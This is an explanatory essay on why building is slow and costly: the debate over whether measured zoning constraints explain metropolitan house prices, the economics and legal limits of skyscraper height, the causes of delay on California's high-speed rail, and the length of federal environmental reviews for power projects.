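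Michael Wiebe, an economist, argues that the test cannot identify the effect of supply limits. A city that blocks new homes also keeps newcomers out, which slows the growth of its population and of the total income that Louie and colleagues use to measure demand. Econlib's *Never reason from a population change* compares the test's reasoning to claiming that Europeans use less petrol because they drive small cars rather than because fuel taxes are high, when the taxes are one reason the cars are small.

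Louie and colleagues answer that they get the same results when they use income per person or population growth separately. More fundamentally, they argue that any rise in demand moves a city along its own supply curve, so a strict city should still show more price growth for each home it adds. The difference could stay hidden only if something else had been making it easier to build in strict cities, especially those where incomes were rising fastest, and nobody has proposed a convincing reason for that. They also looked at the spread of remote work after 2019, which raised demand in some areas for reasons that had little to do with local building, and again found no difference. Their argument seems stronger on this point.

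Salim Furth, a housing researcher, made a similar complaint about total income and added others, which Louie and colleagues address in their *Response to Furth (2025)*. He pointed out that prices grew faster in constrained areas than in unconstrained ones with the same income growth. They reply that if supply limits were the cause, the constrained areas should also have added fewer homes, and they did not. The standard view would hold only if unrelated events had raised supply by about one percentage point a year in unconstrained areas and lowered it by as much in constrained ones. Those effects would be very large, since the whole housing stock grows by only about 1% a year. Louie and colleagues think it more likely that constrained areas became more attractive, or that homes there improved in ways that price indexes don't capture. They have not measured those improvements, and this is probably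 the weakest part of their case.

Furth also suggested looking only at the largest cities. Louie and colleagues reply that economists designed the four measures to compare all metropolitan areas, and that narrower comparisons give the same result.

The same result could also mean that building has become difficult nearly everywhere. Glaeser and Gyourko show that homebuilding has slowed sharply in Sunbelt cities such as Atlanta, Miami and Phoenix, which used to build freely. Between 1970 and 2020, the tendency to build more in higher-priced neighbourhoods weakened in almost every metropolitan area. Lack of land is unlikely to be the reason in Phoenix, which has open country around it and fewer than 3.5 homes per acre in its median neighbourhood. Glaeser and Gyourko consider regulation the most natural explanation but do not prove it. Real construction costs also rose by 25% over two decades.

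If strict rules have spread, an index that ranks cities by strictness would no longer distinguish cities that build many homes from those that build few. This could explain the findings for 2000 to 2020. It is a weaker explanation for why Louie and colleagues found the same pattern from 1980 to 2000, when Sunbelt cities were still growing quickly.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

In an earlier abstract of their paper, Louie and colleagues called "constrained housing supply" relatively unimportant in explaining why house prices rose more in some cities than in others. In February 2026 they revised the abstract to refer to "measured" constraints. This claim is narrower, because actual constraints could still matter if the measures are poor. In the revised abstract they also propose that richer residents mostly want better housing, while a growing population needs more of it.

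Louie, Mondragon and colleagues develop this idea in *Housing Affordability and Housing Demand* (2026), using data from 321 metropolitan areas. Between 2000 and 2020, house prices rose about one-for-one with average income, but average income was almost unrelated to growth in the number of homes. The number of homes followed population, and in about 85% of areas it grew faster than population. They argue that San Francisco became expensive because it created very well-paid jobs for a limited number of people, while Houston added many middle- and low-income jobs and so needed more homes.

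The comparison with population is weaker evidence than it looks. A family that leaves Los Angeles because it cannot afford a home no longer counts in the city's population, so the number of homes can grow faster than the population even during a severe shortage. The housing analyst Kevin Erdmann notes that when poorer families move from Los Angeles to Phoenix, average income rises in Los Angeles and falls in Phoenix, which makes expensive cities look as if they had simply become richer. In *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed*, Erdmann also objects to citywide averages. A shortage that adds $100,000 to every plot doubles the price of a $100,000 home but adds only 10% to a $1 million one, so the burden falls most heavily on poorer neighbourhoods.

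Erdmann says the research's facts are accurate but disputes what they mean. He thinks housing supply became equally unresponsive across the country after 2008, when tighter mortgage lending eliminated much of the market for cheaper new houses and the building industry shrank. He argues that apartments could not make up the shortfall because zoning had long restricted them almost everywhere.

So the critics have not overturned the main statistical finding, that standard measures of strictness poorly predict which metropolitan areas will respond to demand by building. That should worry anyone who uses them to forecast the effect of a reform. But the finding concerns differences in growth between whole metropolitan areas. It cannot show how far prices in one area already exceed costs, or whether a particular garden would be worth more with permission to build on it. Louie and colleagues say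 that some localities clearly block certain kinds of development and that this probably affects prices there. They doubt that it matters for a metropolitan area as a whole, because builders may be able to build elsewhere within it. The size of the zoning tax around San Francisco and Los Angeles is hard to reconcile with that. According to Gyourko and Krimmel, rules have raised land prices everywhere within those two areas by at least a typical household's yearly income, so builders have no cheap suburb to build in instead.

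### Fifty years of high prices in coastal California

Los Angeles's housing stock grew by 7.8% a year in the 1950s and 4.1% in the 1960s, according to Glaeser and Gyourko's figures. Growth fell to 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s, and has not exceeded 0.6% in any decade since. In one of the area's most expensive neighbourhoods, a home cost about 3.5 times the average local income in 1970 and more than 15 times by 2023. In San Francisco, home prices rose by 160% after inflation between 1975 and 1999, while in Dallas they fell by 1%.

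Developers have therefore had a strong reason to build in coastal California for about half a century. But local governments decide what they may build, and many of the people who influence those governments gain from high prices or dislike new development. Almost 66% of American households own their homes. The political scientist Katherine Levine Einstein told Planet Money's *Is the YIMBY movement doomed?* (2026) that she and her colleagues found that people who attended local planning meetings in Massachusetts were older than other residents and much more likely to oppose new housing.

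California has begun to overrule local opposition to new housing, but Gyourko told Planet Money that the big coastal markets still build too little. The AI boom has recently pushed Bay Area rents and house prices up again, and the region is building far too few homes to bring them down.

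## Why are there so few skyscrapers?

A city with no empty land can still add homes and offices by building upwards. Another floor on a tower takes up no extra land, so researchers can compare its value with its construction cost alone. This avoids the arguments over land prices that complicate the same comparison for houses.

### How tall would builders go without limits?

A developer who faces no legal limit keeps adding floors until one more would cost as much as it is worth. Each floor tends to cost more than the one below, in large part because of wind. According to *Why skyscrapers are so short* (2022), doubling a tower's height without changing anything else makes it sway 16 times as far, so taller buildings need much stiffer frames. They also need larger foundations and more complex plumbing, and workers and materials take longer to reach the top.

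Height also uses up floor space, because lifts to the upper floors need shafts that take room from the floors below. According to industry figures used in *Why is Manhattan So Expensive?* (Glaeser, Gyourko and Saks, 2005), owners can sell or let only 64% of a high-rise's floor area. The rest goes to lobbies, lifts, fire stairs and machinery, so a builder has to construct about 1.56 square feet for every square foot that brings in money.

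In *The Skyscraper Revolution*, Ahlfeldt, Baum-Snow and Jedwab (2026) model the cost of a building with *S* floors as *c* × *S*^(1+*θ*) for each square foot of land it covers, where *c* is the cost per square foot of a single-storey building and *θ* measures how quickly the cost per square foot of floor space rises with height. They estimate that *θ* is about 0.2 where bedrock lies at a convenient depth for foundations and more than 1 where it is very deep. The most profitable height is the one at which the price of a square foot of floor space, *p*, equals the cost per square foot of building slightly higher, (1+*θ*) × *c* × *S*^*θ*.

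Suppose that *c* is $100, *θ* is 0.5, floor space sells for $900 per square foot, and the building covers a plot of 10,000 square feet.

| Floors | Average cost per sq ft | Cost per sq ft of one more floor | Sales minus construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $400 | About $600 | $80 million |
| 25 | $500 | About $750 | $100 million |
| 36 | $600 | About $900 | $108 million |
| 49 | $700 | About $1,050 | $98 million |

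The developer would choose to build 36 floors. If the law allows only 16, the building would have 160,000 square feet of floor space instead of 360,000, even though a 17th floor would cost $600 per square foot to build and sell for $900.

If robots cut construction costs by a third, the best height without the cap would rise to 81 floors, or somewhat fewer once new towers began to push prices down. With the cap, the building would still have 16 floors. Its surplus would grow from $80 million to about $101 million, and most of the increase would probably go to the landowner.

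### The cost of an extra floor in Manhattan

Glaeser and colleagues gathered the prices of 23,060 Manhattan condominiums (individually owned apartments) sold between 1984 and 2002. They compared these with the construction costs that builders use to prepare budgets. Adding a floor to a typical apartment tower cost at most about $275 per square foot, and they assumed $300 to be safe. By 2001 the average apartment sold for more than $600 per square foot, twice the assumed cost. Even in 1996, when the market was weak, prices were 17% above cost.

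Developers did not keep the whole difference as profit. Much of it went on land, lawyers, lobbying and interest during long delays.

The gap probably did not arise because a few builders controlled the market and kept prices high. More than 100 apartment builders had their headquarters in Manhattan and another 329 were elsewhere in New York City, most of them small. Towers had not become too difficult to build either. In the 1970s, as many as 80% of apartments in new Manhattan buildings were in towers of more than 20 storeys, and by the 1990s the share had fallen to 44%.

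Builders had also stopped responding to prices. From 1955 to 1979, the number of new homes permitted tended to rise in the year after prices went up, but in the 1980s and 1990s it did not. Manhattan permitted about 13,000 homes in 1960 alone, but only 21,000 in the whole of the 1990s.

Glaeser and colleagues infer the effect of regulation by ruling out other causes, without measuring the effect of any particular rule. Their figures are cautious in comparing the price of older apartments with the cost of new ones, but may be too high because they value an extra floor at current prices, which would fall if every new building were taller. Still, a price twice the cost leaves plenty of room for error, and the study makes a good case that the law kept new towers shorter than builders wanted. It is less informative about why so few towers were built at all because, as Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge,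 the cost of land and site preparation may also have risen.

### The laws that keep buildings low

A height limit is the simplest restriction. In Washington, DC, the Height of Buildings Act of 1910 generally limits a building to the width of the street in front of it plus 20 feet, with a maximum of 130 feet, or about a dozen floors, on most commercial streets. Congress passed the act, so the city cannot repeal it. Weak demand cannot explain Washington's low skyline, because developers have built towers nearly 400 feet tall in Rosslyn, just across the Potomac River in Virginia, where the act does not apply.

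Most cities rely more on a floor-area ratio, which limits a building's total floor space to a multiple of the area of its plot. With a ratio of 10, a plot of 10,000 square feet can hold 100,000 square feet of floor space. The developer may build ten floors that cover the whole plot or 20 that cover half of it, but the total floor space is the same.

In New York, developers can sometimes pay to exceed these limits. Glaeser and colleagues describe one who paid a little over $100 per square foot for the right to build 13 of the 24 residential floors in a new tower. Another increased the height of a tower on East 51st Street from 27 storeys to 32 by building homes for poorer elderly people nearby. The second developer said the last five floors cost $135 per square foot to build, and reported selling an apartment on the 29th floor for about $1,500 per square foot.

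In historic districts, officials can reject a building even if it complies with the zoning. In 2000 New York's Landmarks Preservation Commission rejected a 17-storey apartment building on the site of a one-storey bank in Carnegie Hill, on the Upper East Side. The developer had acquired the necessary air rights, and buildings at least as tall stood within sight, but wealthy neighbours campaigned against the project. Construction of a nine-storey building began about three years later. *Why is Manhattan Housing So Expensive?* (NBER, 2004) points out that limits on new building also raise the value of the neighbours' own homes.

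Sightline rules protect views of landmarks. The Leadenhall Building in London tapers steeply to preserve a view of St Paul's Cathedral. Paris went much further in the 1970s by banning new buildings of more than seven storeys from its centre, two years after the unpopular Tour Montparnasse was completed.

Building codes can also keep buildings low by making the next floor much more expensive. American codes generally allow five or six storeys of light wooden framing, and they add costly requirements for buildings above seven storeys. Many developers therefore stop at four or five wooden storeys on top of one or two concrete ones.

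### How much height is missing worldwide?

Jedwab, Barr and Brueckner (2021), in *Cities Without Skylines*, estimate how much taller the world's cities would be under looser rules. They used a database of 16,369 buildings, most of them over 80 metres tall, to calculate total building height per urban resident in 158 countries. They then chose eight rich democracies that have many tall buildings for their economic conditions, including Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and measured how building height there had changed with urban incomes and farmland values since 1950. Farmland values matter because expensive farmland makes outward growth costlier for a city.

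The same relationship can be used to predict, for every country, the combined height of the tall buildings it would have if it built as freely as those eight. The world's tall buildings had a combined height of 2,198 kilometres in 2020, compared with a predicted 4,828. The difference equals about 6,000 Empire State Buildings.

| Country | Total shortfall (km) | Shortfall per million urban residents (km) |
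|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,468 | 6 |
| Taiwan | 219 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 172 | 3 |
| Germany | 168 | 3 |
| Ireland | 63 | 21 |

Ireland, which has the largest shortfall per urban resident, had no building of 100 metres or more when Barr (2021) discussed the result. In a separate analysis of American states, California accounts for 48–61% of the national shortfall. Worldwide, shortfalls are largest in the centres of big cities, and in rich countries they come mainly from a lack of residential towers.

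The worldwide total depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. When Jedwab and colleagues added six middle-income countries to the original eight, the predicted total fell to 2,046 kilometres, less than the world already has. Even then, 31 countries fell short, by a combined 919 kilometres. Country rankings also differ between studies. South Korea had the seventh-largest total shortfall in the earlier study, even though it was one of the eight benchmark countries. A later index by Barr and Jedwab (2023) ranks it first for building tall after accounting for population, income and other factors. Slovenia had the third-largest percentage shortfall in the earlier study but ranks third in the later index.

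Regulation does not account for the whole shortfall either. Countries that allowed higher floor-area ratios tended to have smaller gaps, but in the simplest comparison these ratios explained only 3% of the variation. In a revised abstract from August 2021, Jedwab, Barr and Brueckner (2021) attribute the gaps to "regulatory and other constraints". One of these is scattered ownership in old cities, where a developer may have to buy out many owners to assemble a large enough plot.

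### What taller cities would gain

Cities with more tall buildings hold more people on less land, but growing cities also build more towers, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Ahlfeldt and colleagues isolate the effect of tall buildings by comparing large cities that have bedrock at a convenient depth with similar cities that don't. As towers became cheaper to build after 1975, especially in developing countries, the cities with suitable bedrock built more of them. Bedrock should have little other effect on a city's growth. The estimates imply that doubling the total height of a city's tall buildings raises its population by about 9% and reduces its built-up area by about 10%.

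They then model what would happen if every city removed its height limits. Wages would rise by about 10% in the cities of rich countries and 5% in those of developing countries, because people and firms are more productive when they are closer together. Workers would also have shorter commutes. Average rents would rise as higher wages attracted newcomers, but workers' overall welfare would improve by 7.0% in rich countries and 3.7% in developing ones. *The economics of skyscrapers* (Ahlfeldt and Barr, 2022) likewise finds that height limits make large cities smaller and reduce the benefits of concentration.

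These would be one-off gains, and their size is uncertain. Ahlfeldt and colleagues infer how much each city restricts height by comparing it with the similar cities that build the most. A less demanding comparison cuts the estimated worldwide welfare gain from 4.3% to 2.3%.

The model also shows that removing height limits would reduce total land values in rich countries by 8.1%, which may explain why the limits last. Land in city centres would become more valuable, but compact cities need less land at their edges. If automation cut the cost of height (*θ* in the formula) by 20%, the worldwide welfare loss from height limits would grow from 4.3% to 5.3%.

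### Weak demand, high costs or dislike of towers?

Most places have no skyscrapers because demand is too weak. Poor countries have few because their residents and businesses cannot afford them. Demand is also too weak in many districts of rich cities. In the 1990s, condominiums in New York's outer boroughs were worth about $149 per square foot on average, well below the cost of building a tower, so a developer would have lost money on a tower there even with permission to build it.

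Very few towers exceed 100 storeys because building higher becomes increasingly expensive. On expensive city land, developers have traditionally put the most profitable height for an office building at about 60 to 70 storeys, and the planners of the Empire State Building calculated 75. Some owners build higher for prestige, and the top 29% of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, the world's tallest building, is unoccupied. But cost cannot explain why buildings in central Paris rise no higher than seven storeys.

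Apartment prices in Manhattan give no sign that buyers avoided towers. Apartments sold for an average of $573 per square foot in buildings of at least 40 storeys, compared with $400 in those of 10 to 19. Taller buildings may also have had better locations and finishes, so the difference does not measure the value of height alone.

Neighbours may object to towers because they block views, cast shadows, and strike many people as cold and out of scale with the street. Barr thinks this objection deserves serious discussion, but argues that residents who vote to keep their city low should admit that they are putting its appearance ahead of affordable housing. Glaeser and colleagues found that the harms to neighbours, even combined, were not large enough to justify Manhattan prices at twice the cost of construction. However, a historic skyline is hard to value, and Jedwab and colleagues did not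 try. Neighbours who dislike towers can usually stop them only through the law, so their preferences help explain the legal limits and are not a separate explanation for the lack of skyscrapers.

### The Empire State Building and One Vanderbilt

The Empire State Building opened in May 1931, only 20 months after its developers announced the project in August 1929. Construction began in March 1930 and took about 13 months. The developers did not have to persuade officials to accept the building's height, because New York's 1916 zoning code allowed a tower of any height over a quarter of its plot, as long as the rest of the building stepped back as it rose.

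One Vanderbilt, an office tower beside Grand Central Terminal, needed a zoning change. The City Council approved it in May 2015, roughly a year after the developer, SL Green, made its plans public. In return, SL Green agreed to pay for improvements to the neighbouring station. Construction took almost four years, from October 2016 to September 2020.

Slow construction delayed One Vanderbilt more than the approval process did. Building it as quickly as the Empire State Building would have saved nearly three years, while by-right approval would have saved about one. This comparison leaves out some legal delay, because the city had proposed allowing larger buildings across the whole district but withdrew that plan in 2013.

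More than 3,000 people worked on the Empire State Building at the peak of construction, under much looser safety rules than today's. Machines could do the work of that many people without putting anyone at risk. If they cut construction time to the Empire State Building's 13 months, a project like One Vanderbilt would take about as long to get the council's approval as to build.

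## Why is California's high-speed rail so late?

A railway, unlike a tower on a single plot, needs land along its whole route and agreement from the owners of the roads, pipes and tracks it crosses. Californians voted in 2008 to help pay for a high-speed line between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and eighteen years later no part of it carries passengers. Official accounts trace the delay to land purchases, utilities, lawsuits, poor management and a lack of money, and hardly mention a lack of workers.

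### What voters were promised and what exists

In November 2008 voters passed Proposition 1A, which authorised $9.95 billion in state bonds. Of this, $7.5 billion was for planning and building the railway, according to the California State Auditor's *California High-Speed Rail Authority* (2018). State law requires the railway to be designed so that a nonstop trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can take two hours and 40 minutes. Courthouse News gives the original price as about $33 billion and the completion date as 2018, although 2020 is quoted more often.

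The California High-Speed Rail Authority, the state agency in charge, now plans to open 171 miles between Merced and Bakersfield first. Both cities are in the Central Valley, the farming region between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan* (2026) estimates that this section will cost $35.7 billion and be finished in 2032. The whole line, including an extension to Anaheim, would cost $126 billion and could open in 2040 if the state found the money.

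Even the $126 billion would pay for less than the Authority once planned. In 2024 it estimated that the whole line would cost $128 billion. A more detailed method later raised the estimate for the same design to $231 billion, and the Authority brought the total back down by simplifying the design and using more existing track.

By February 2026 the Authority had spent $15 billion. The Washington Examiner's *California high-speed rail update* puts the figure at $18 billion a few months later, which would mean the Authority had spent much faster than before. On the first 119 miles, crews had finished 61 bridges, viaducts and other structures by the time of the plan, and 31 remained. They had also completed 81 miles of guideway, the bed that will carry the track. Track-laying had still not begun in mid-September, when *California high-speed rail project faces cost, delay and construction questions*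 (Mullick, 2026) described it as approaching.

The opening date may well slip again. In February 2025 the project's inspector general concluded that the Authority was unlikely to finish the Merced to Bakersfield section on schedule (OIG-HSR, *Merced to Bakersfield Segment*, 2025). According to Trains' *Inspector General says California high speed rail is unlikely to meet current*, the target was then 2030, or 2033 at the latest, and the Authority called the conclusion premature. The Authority has since moved the target to 2032. KPBS (2026) reports that the schedule slipped by nine months between August 2025 and March 2026 and that the Authority's plan did not explain why.

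### Building contracts before land

In 2010 the federal government awarded the project $2.6 billion under a stimulus law meant to create jobs quickly. The grant required the Authority to finish construction in the Central Valley by 2017. To meet that deadline, the Authority signed its first building contract in August 2013, before it had bought enough land, arranged to move utilities or reached agreements with other railways.

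The Authority knew the risks, because its consultants had listed all three problems in 2011. Its chief engineer told the California State Auditor that the Authority also wanted to show progress while opponents were trying to stop the project. The Eno Center for Transportation's *California Auditor Questions Completion Timetable for High-Speed Rail Project* (2018) also criticises the federal government for funding a project that was not ready to build with money that would expire if it was not spent in time.

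The three Central Valley contracts were originally worth $2.5 billion. By mid-2018, changes had added more than $600 million, and the Authority expected to need another $1.6 billion. The federal government had extended its deadline to December 2022, but the auditor calculated that crews would have to work twice as fast to meet it and would finish in 2027 at their existing pace. That forecast has held up fairly well, since about a third of the structures were still unfinished in 2026.

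Weak management made the contracts more expensive. One contractor asked for more than $21 million for unexpected bridge work. The firm overseeing the contract thought the work should cost $7.4 million, but the Authority agreed to pay $18.6 million and could not document why. The auditor also reviewed nine planning, engineering and consulting contracts worth $1.3 billion and found that none of the contract managers had kept the required log of what the contractors delivered.

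### Buying land parcel by parcel

To buy a parcel, the Authority surveys it, works out how much of it the railway needs and makes the owner an offer. If they cannot agree on a price, the Authority can go to court to take the land by eminent domain. The first contract, for a stretch through Fresno, required about 400 properties. If each had a 99% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance of all 400 being ready on time would be less than 2%. Crews can work around some gaps, but they cannot build a viaduct's supports on land the Authority does not control.

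A lawsuit made the problem worse. In 2011 opponents claimed in court that the Authority had not met the legal conditions for issuing the bonds it needed to pay for land. A court ruled against the Authority, effectively freezing the bond money, on the day the Authority signed its first building contract. The Authority eventually won on appeal, but by then the contractor had lost a lot of time.

Delays in acquiring land extended the first contract's deadline by 17 months and cost $64 million. Across all three contracts, the delays cost more than $115 million, partly for labour and equipment that contractors had committed to the project but could not use. Faster machines would not have prevented these delays, because they would have been idle too.

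The Authority was still behind schedule on land in early 2025, according to B2B Local's *California watchdog says high-speed rail on track to blow more deadlines*. By May 2026 it had delivered every parcel for the first 119 miles to its contractors, nearly 13 years after signing the first contract. The land should cost about $1.8 billion, or 9% of the total for that stretch, so the delay in getting it hurt the project more than its price did. The extensions to Merced and Bakersfield need about 500 more parcels, and reaching the Bay Area and Los Angeles will take thousands.

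### Pipes, cables and other railways

The Authority originally set aside $69 million to pay utility companies to move their lines for the first construction contract. It realised that the companies would not finish in time, and in June 2015 it gave the work to its own contractor. The estimated cost rose to $216 million in February 2017 and $396 million in April 2018, compared with $970 million for the whole original construction contract.

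Most of that increase came from poor planning, not regulation. As the California State Auditor points out, somebody would have had to move the pipes and cables anyway, and the Authority had badly underestimated the work. But waiting for agreements also caused delay. On the second contract, the Authority and the utility PG&E took more than a year after the contract was signed to settle who would move what.

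Other railways could refuse access to their land. The first contractor designed a bridge with a pillar on land owned by Union Pacific, a freight railway, because the Authority and Union Pacific had not yet agreed on what the railway would allow. Union Pacific refused, and the redesign cost the Authority $414,000. Freight companies also insisted on barriers to keep derailed freight trains off the high-speed tracks. The Authority expected these to cost $315 million, though at least some of that money buys protection from accidents.

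The California High-Speed Rail Authority had to deal with 80 bodies to build the first 119 miles. It lists five federal agencies, eight state departments, six cities, five counties, 31 utility owners, 22 water districts and similar agencies, and three freight railways. Each had its own standards and timetable, and a delay at one could hold up work that also depended on several others.

The Authority has an interest in stressing how many outsiders it had to satisfy. The auditor had less reason to protect the Authority, and put more weight on its decision to hire builders before dealing with those outsiders. Both accounts can be true, because the outside bodies had the legal power to cause delay and the early contracts made each delay more expensive.

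### Environmental review and local demands

The Authority divided the line into sections and reviewed each one separately under federal law and CEQA, California's environmental review law. It approved the reviews for Merced to Fresno in 2012 and Fresno to Bakersfield in 2014. It did not release a draft for the 30 miles between Los Angeles and Anaheim until December 2025. *Long Wait for State High-Speed Rail* (Welk, 2026) reports that the Authority's board approved environmental documents in late October 2026, almost 18 years after the vote. The review has probably not delayed trains to Anaheim so far, because the Authority has no money to build that section.

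Opponents also sued under CEQA. In 2008, Atherton, a wealthy town south of San Francisco, and several allies challenged the chosen route into the Bay Area. A court found in 2009 that parts of the environmental review were inadequate. The Authority revised it, and an appeals court upheld the revised version in 2014. The costs of such suits are hard to isolate, and the auditor's breakdown of the Central Valley overruns does not list them separately. The Authority says that environmental permit conditions slowed construction there and raised costs, but not by how much.

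Local demands can raise or lower the cost of the line. The Authority first planned separate tracks for its trains between San Francisco and San Jose. Local governments worried about the effect on their communities, and costs were rising, so in 2012 the Authority agreed to share the tracks of Caltrain, the local commuter railway. This cut the estimated cost of the section from $13.6 billion to $5.6 billion, but limited the line to four high-speed trains an hour instead of 12.

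In Shafter, a small city north of Bakersfield, the Authority wants to keep both its own tracks and a freight line at ground level. If the city does not accept this, the Authority expects to pay $1.5–1.7 billion more and finish eight months later.

The state itself makes the largest demand. A 2022 law calls for two tracks along the whole Merced–Bakersfield section and stations in the centres of both cities. The Authority estimates that this would cost about $48 billion and take more than five years longer than its $35.7 billion plan. The cheaper plan puts Merced's station south of the city, and the legislature would have to amend the law to allow that.

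### A railway without the money to finish it

The Authority has never had enough money to build the whole route from San Francisco to Los Angeles, so it could not have finished the line even with instant approval of every permit. The construction money in the 2008 bonds covered less than a quarter of the original $33 billion price. By 2018 the Authority had secured $12.7 billion for a line that it then expected to cost $77.3 billion.

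California now gives the project $1 billion a year until 2045 from its carbon market, in which companies buy permits to emit greenhouse gases. The Merced–Bakersfield section still needs about $20.6 billion. If the carbon money were the only source and the Authority could not borrow against it, raising that amount would take more than 20 years, even before inflation.

The inspector general warned in August 2026 that the Authority could run out of money as soon as December 2027 and faced a $9.5 billion funding gap over five years (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *California high-speed rail could run out of money by 2027*). Construction need not stop then, because the Authority could borrow or bring in private partners, although loans would raise the final cost (Streetsblog California, *The Death of California High Speed Rail Is Greatly Exaggerated Again*, 2026).

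The project also lost about $4 billion in federal grants. The Federal Railroad Administration began reviewing its agreements with the state in February 2025, concluded that the Authority had no workable plan to meet its commitments, and ended the grants that summer. The Authority responded that the federal government was not a reliable partner. President Trump had long attacked the project, so politics probably played a part. But records obtained by CBS News for *What's behind the $4B cut in federal funding for California's high-speed rail?* show that the state gave the federal government grounds to complain. It had twice missed deadlines to buy trains, and it dropped its lawsuit over the grants weeks after missing a new deadline.

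State law makes the funding problem worse by fixing the order of construction. The Authority may not start work on the tunnels that would connect the Central Valley to the coast until it has finished the Merced–Bakersfield section, according to the High Speed Rail Alliance's *California High Speed Rail Pitches New Path Forward with 2026 Business Plan*. The Authority expects that section to lose $86–96 million in its first full year of service. The law thus delays a line from San Francisco to Bakersfield, which should earn an operating profit of at least $628 million in its first year, a profit that would help to attract private investors.

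### How much of the cost increase is legal?

By mid-2018 the auditor could attribute about $357 million in extra Central Valley costs to land delays, utilities and the demands of outside parties. The Central Valley contracts covered roughly a quarter of the route. If these problems had added costs at the same rate along the whole line, the total would have been about $1.4 billion, or 3% of the roughly $44 billion by which the line's estimated cost had risen since 2008.

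This calculation leaves out several legal costs. Delay exposes a project to inflation, for example, and concrete prices rose 51% in the five years before the 2026 plan. Designers may also choose viaducts or tunnels because they expect opposition to cheaper routes. Still, much of the increase must come from poor early estimates, design changes and higher prices. The jump from $128 billion to $231 billion for the 2024 design came with a new estimating method, before anyone had started building most of the line.

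Legal obstacles explain more of the lost time. In the Central Valley, the most clearly documented delays came from acquiring land, defending the bond lawsuit and negotiating agreements with utilities and railways.

### Was there a shortage of workers?

The California High-Speed Rail Authority's list of 14 main risks to the project includes funding, land, permits and relations with outside parties, but not a shortage of workers. The Authority's only sign of concern about labour is a remark that it spreads out its contracts to avoid straining the labour market. An average of 1,400 people worked on its construction sites each day in 2025, and more than 300 people had graduated from a local training centre by that November.

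CalMatters' *Construction crews on California high-speed rail are doing their job. Politicians aren't* (2026), a guest opinion piece, likewise attributes the slow pace to lawmakers. A labour shortage could be hidden in contractors' prices, because firms that expect trouble hiring will charge more. But land delays left workers under contract with nothing to do, which would not have happened if labour had been the main constraint.

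The table shows what would probably remain of each cause if machines did all the physical work for free.

| Cause of delay | Amount or date | Type | With free labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchases | $115 million by 2018; 17 months on the first contract | Legal and managerial | Most of the wait remains |
| Bond lawsuit | Filed 2011; money frozen in 2013 | Legal | Remains |
| Moving utilities | $215 million by 2018 | Mostly managerial | Work becomes cheap; agreements remain |
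| Other railways and outside parties | $27 million by 2018; $315 million expected for barriers | Legal | Permission still needed; barriers become cheaper |
| Environmental review | 2012 to 2026, by section | Legal | Drafting could speed up; comment periods and lawsuits remain |
| Early building contracts | Contributed to $600 million in changes by 2018 | Managerial | Bad planning remains; idle crews cost less |
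| Lack of funds | $9.5 billion gap over five years | Financial | Shrinks, but does not disappear |

Free labour would help more with funding than with approvals. If it halved the remaining $20.6 billion cost of the Merced–Bakersfield section, paying the rest with only the project's revenue from California's carbon market would still take about ten years.

Very fast machines would help more now than in 2013. On the first 119 miles, the Authority has delivered all the land and moved 93% of the utilities. The machines could probably finish the remaining structures and lay the track within months, if the Authority could pay for materials and equipment. On the extensions at either end, construction would soon have to wait for land again.

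### What other countries do differently

France built its high-speed line from Tours to Bordeaux for $8 billion, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority. The line is about 188 miles long, so it cost roughly $43 million a mile, compared with $209 million a mile between Merced and Bakersfield. The Californian figure includes trains, stations and inflation up to the early 2030s. But trains and stations account for only about $2 billion, and even if the French cost were doubled to allow for inflation, California would be paying more than twice as much. Terrain does not explain the difference either, because both lines cross mostly gentle country.

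Other countries have built high-speed rail much faster than California. Japan built its first line, about 320 miles from Tokyo to Osaka, between 1959 and 1964, although it cost about twice as much as planned. China built the 819-mile line from Beijing to Shanghai in just over three years and opened it in 2011. Spain has opened far more high-speed line since 2008 than the roughly 500 miles California plans between San Francisco and Anaheim.

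France and Spain are better guides than China to what California could do, because the Chinese government owns urban land and residents there have little power to stop a national project in court. France and Spain both protect private property and must follow European environmental law, so such protections alone do not make a railway take decades.

In France, the public can object to a route at a formal inquiry. The government may then declare the project a "public utility", which allows the railway to take the land it needs along the approved route. Opponents can challenge the declaration in court. Landowners can ask a separate judge to set the price of their land, but this does not reopen the choice of route. France issued the declarations for the Tours–Bordeaux line in 2006 and 2009, signed the contract to finance and build it in 2011, and opened it in 2017. The process settled the route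 and the right to take land before the builder was hired, though it was not especially quick.

Spanish law allows the state to occupy land for urgent public works before the price is final. Californian courts can also grant early possession, so the difference in legal powers is smaller than it first appears. Secure funding and the order of work probably matter more.

California could adopt part of this approach without changing any law. In 2018 the California State Auditor recommended that the Authority set firm targets for land, utilities and outside agreements, and meet them before signing another building contract. Other changes need the legislature's help. The Authority wants reasonable deadlines for utilities and narrow CEQA exemptions for the line's power connections. It warned that costs could rise by about 10% without the new powers and policies it sought. LAist's *California high-speed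 rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026) reports that most of the legislation the Authority needed to stay on schedule failed that year.

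## How long do permits and lawsuits hold up power plants and grids?

An economy that doubled its output every year would have to expand its power supply almost as fast, unless its energy use per unit of output fell sharply. American power projects need many of the same permissions as California's railway, and most also need a connection to the grid. Getting that connection is probably a bigger obstacle for a typical solar or wind farm than federal environmental review.

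### Federal reviews have become shorter

Most power projects don't need an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of federal review. Agencies prepare one only for actions likely to have significant effects. Offshore wind farms, large solar farms on federal desert land and long interstate gas pipelines often need one, but a solar farm on private land that needs no federal permit or money does not.

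*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives official figures from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews. About 99% of federal environmental reviews are of the two shorter kinds. The table covers the rest, which are environmental impact statements, and measures the time from an agency's public notice that it will prepare one to the final version.

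| Year of final statement | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (years) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

The 2024 median was only 20% below the 2010 level, so much of the recent fall reversed an earlier rise.

The mean review time is higher than the median because a few reviews take extremely long. From 2021 to 2024, the median time from the notice to the agency's formal decision was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8. Between 2010 and 2018, the median was 3.5 years and the mean was 4.5. Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

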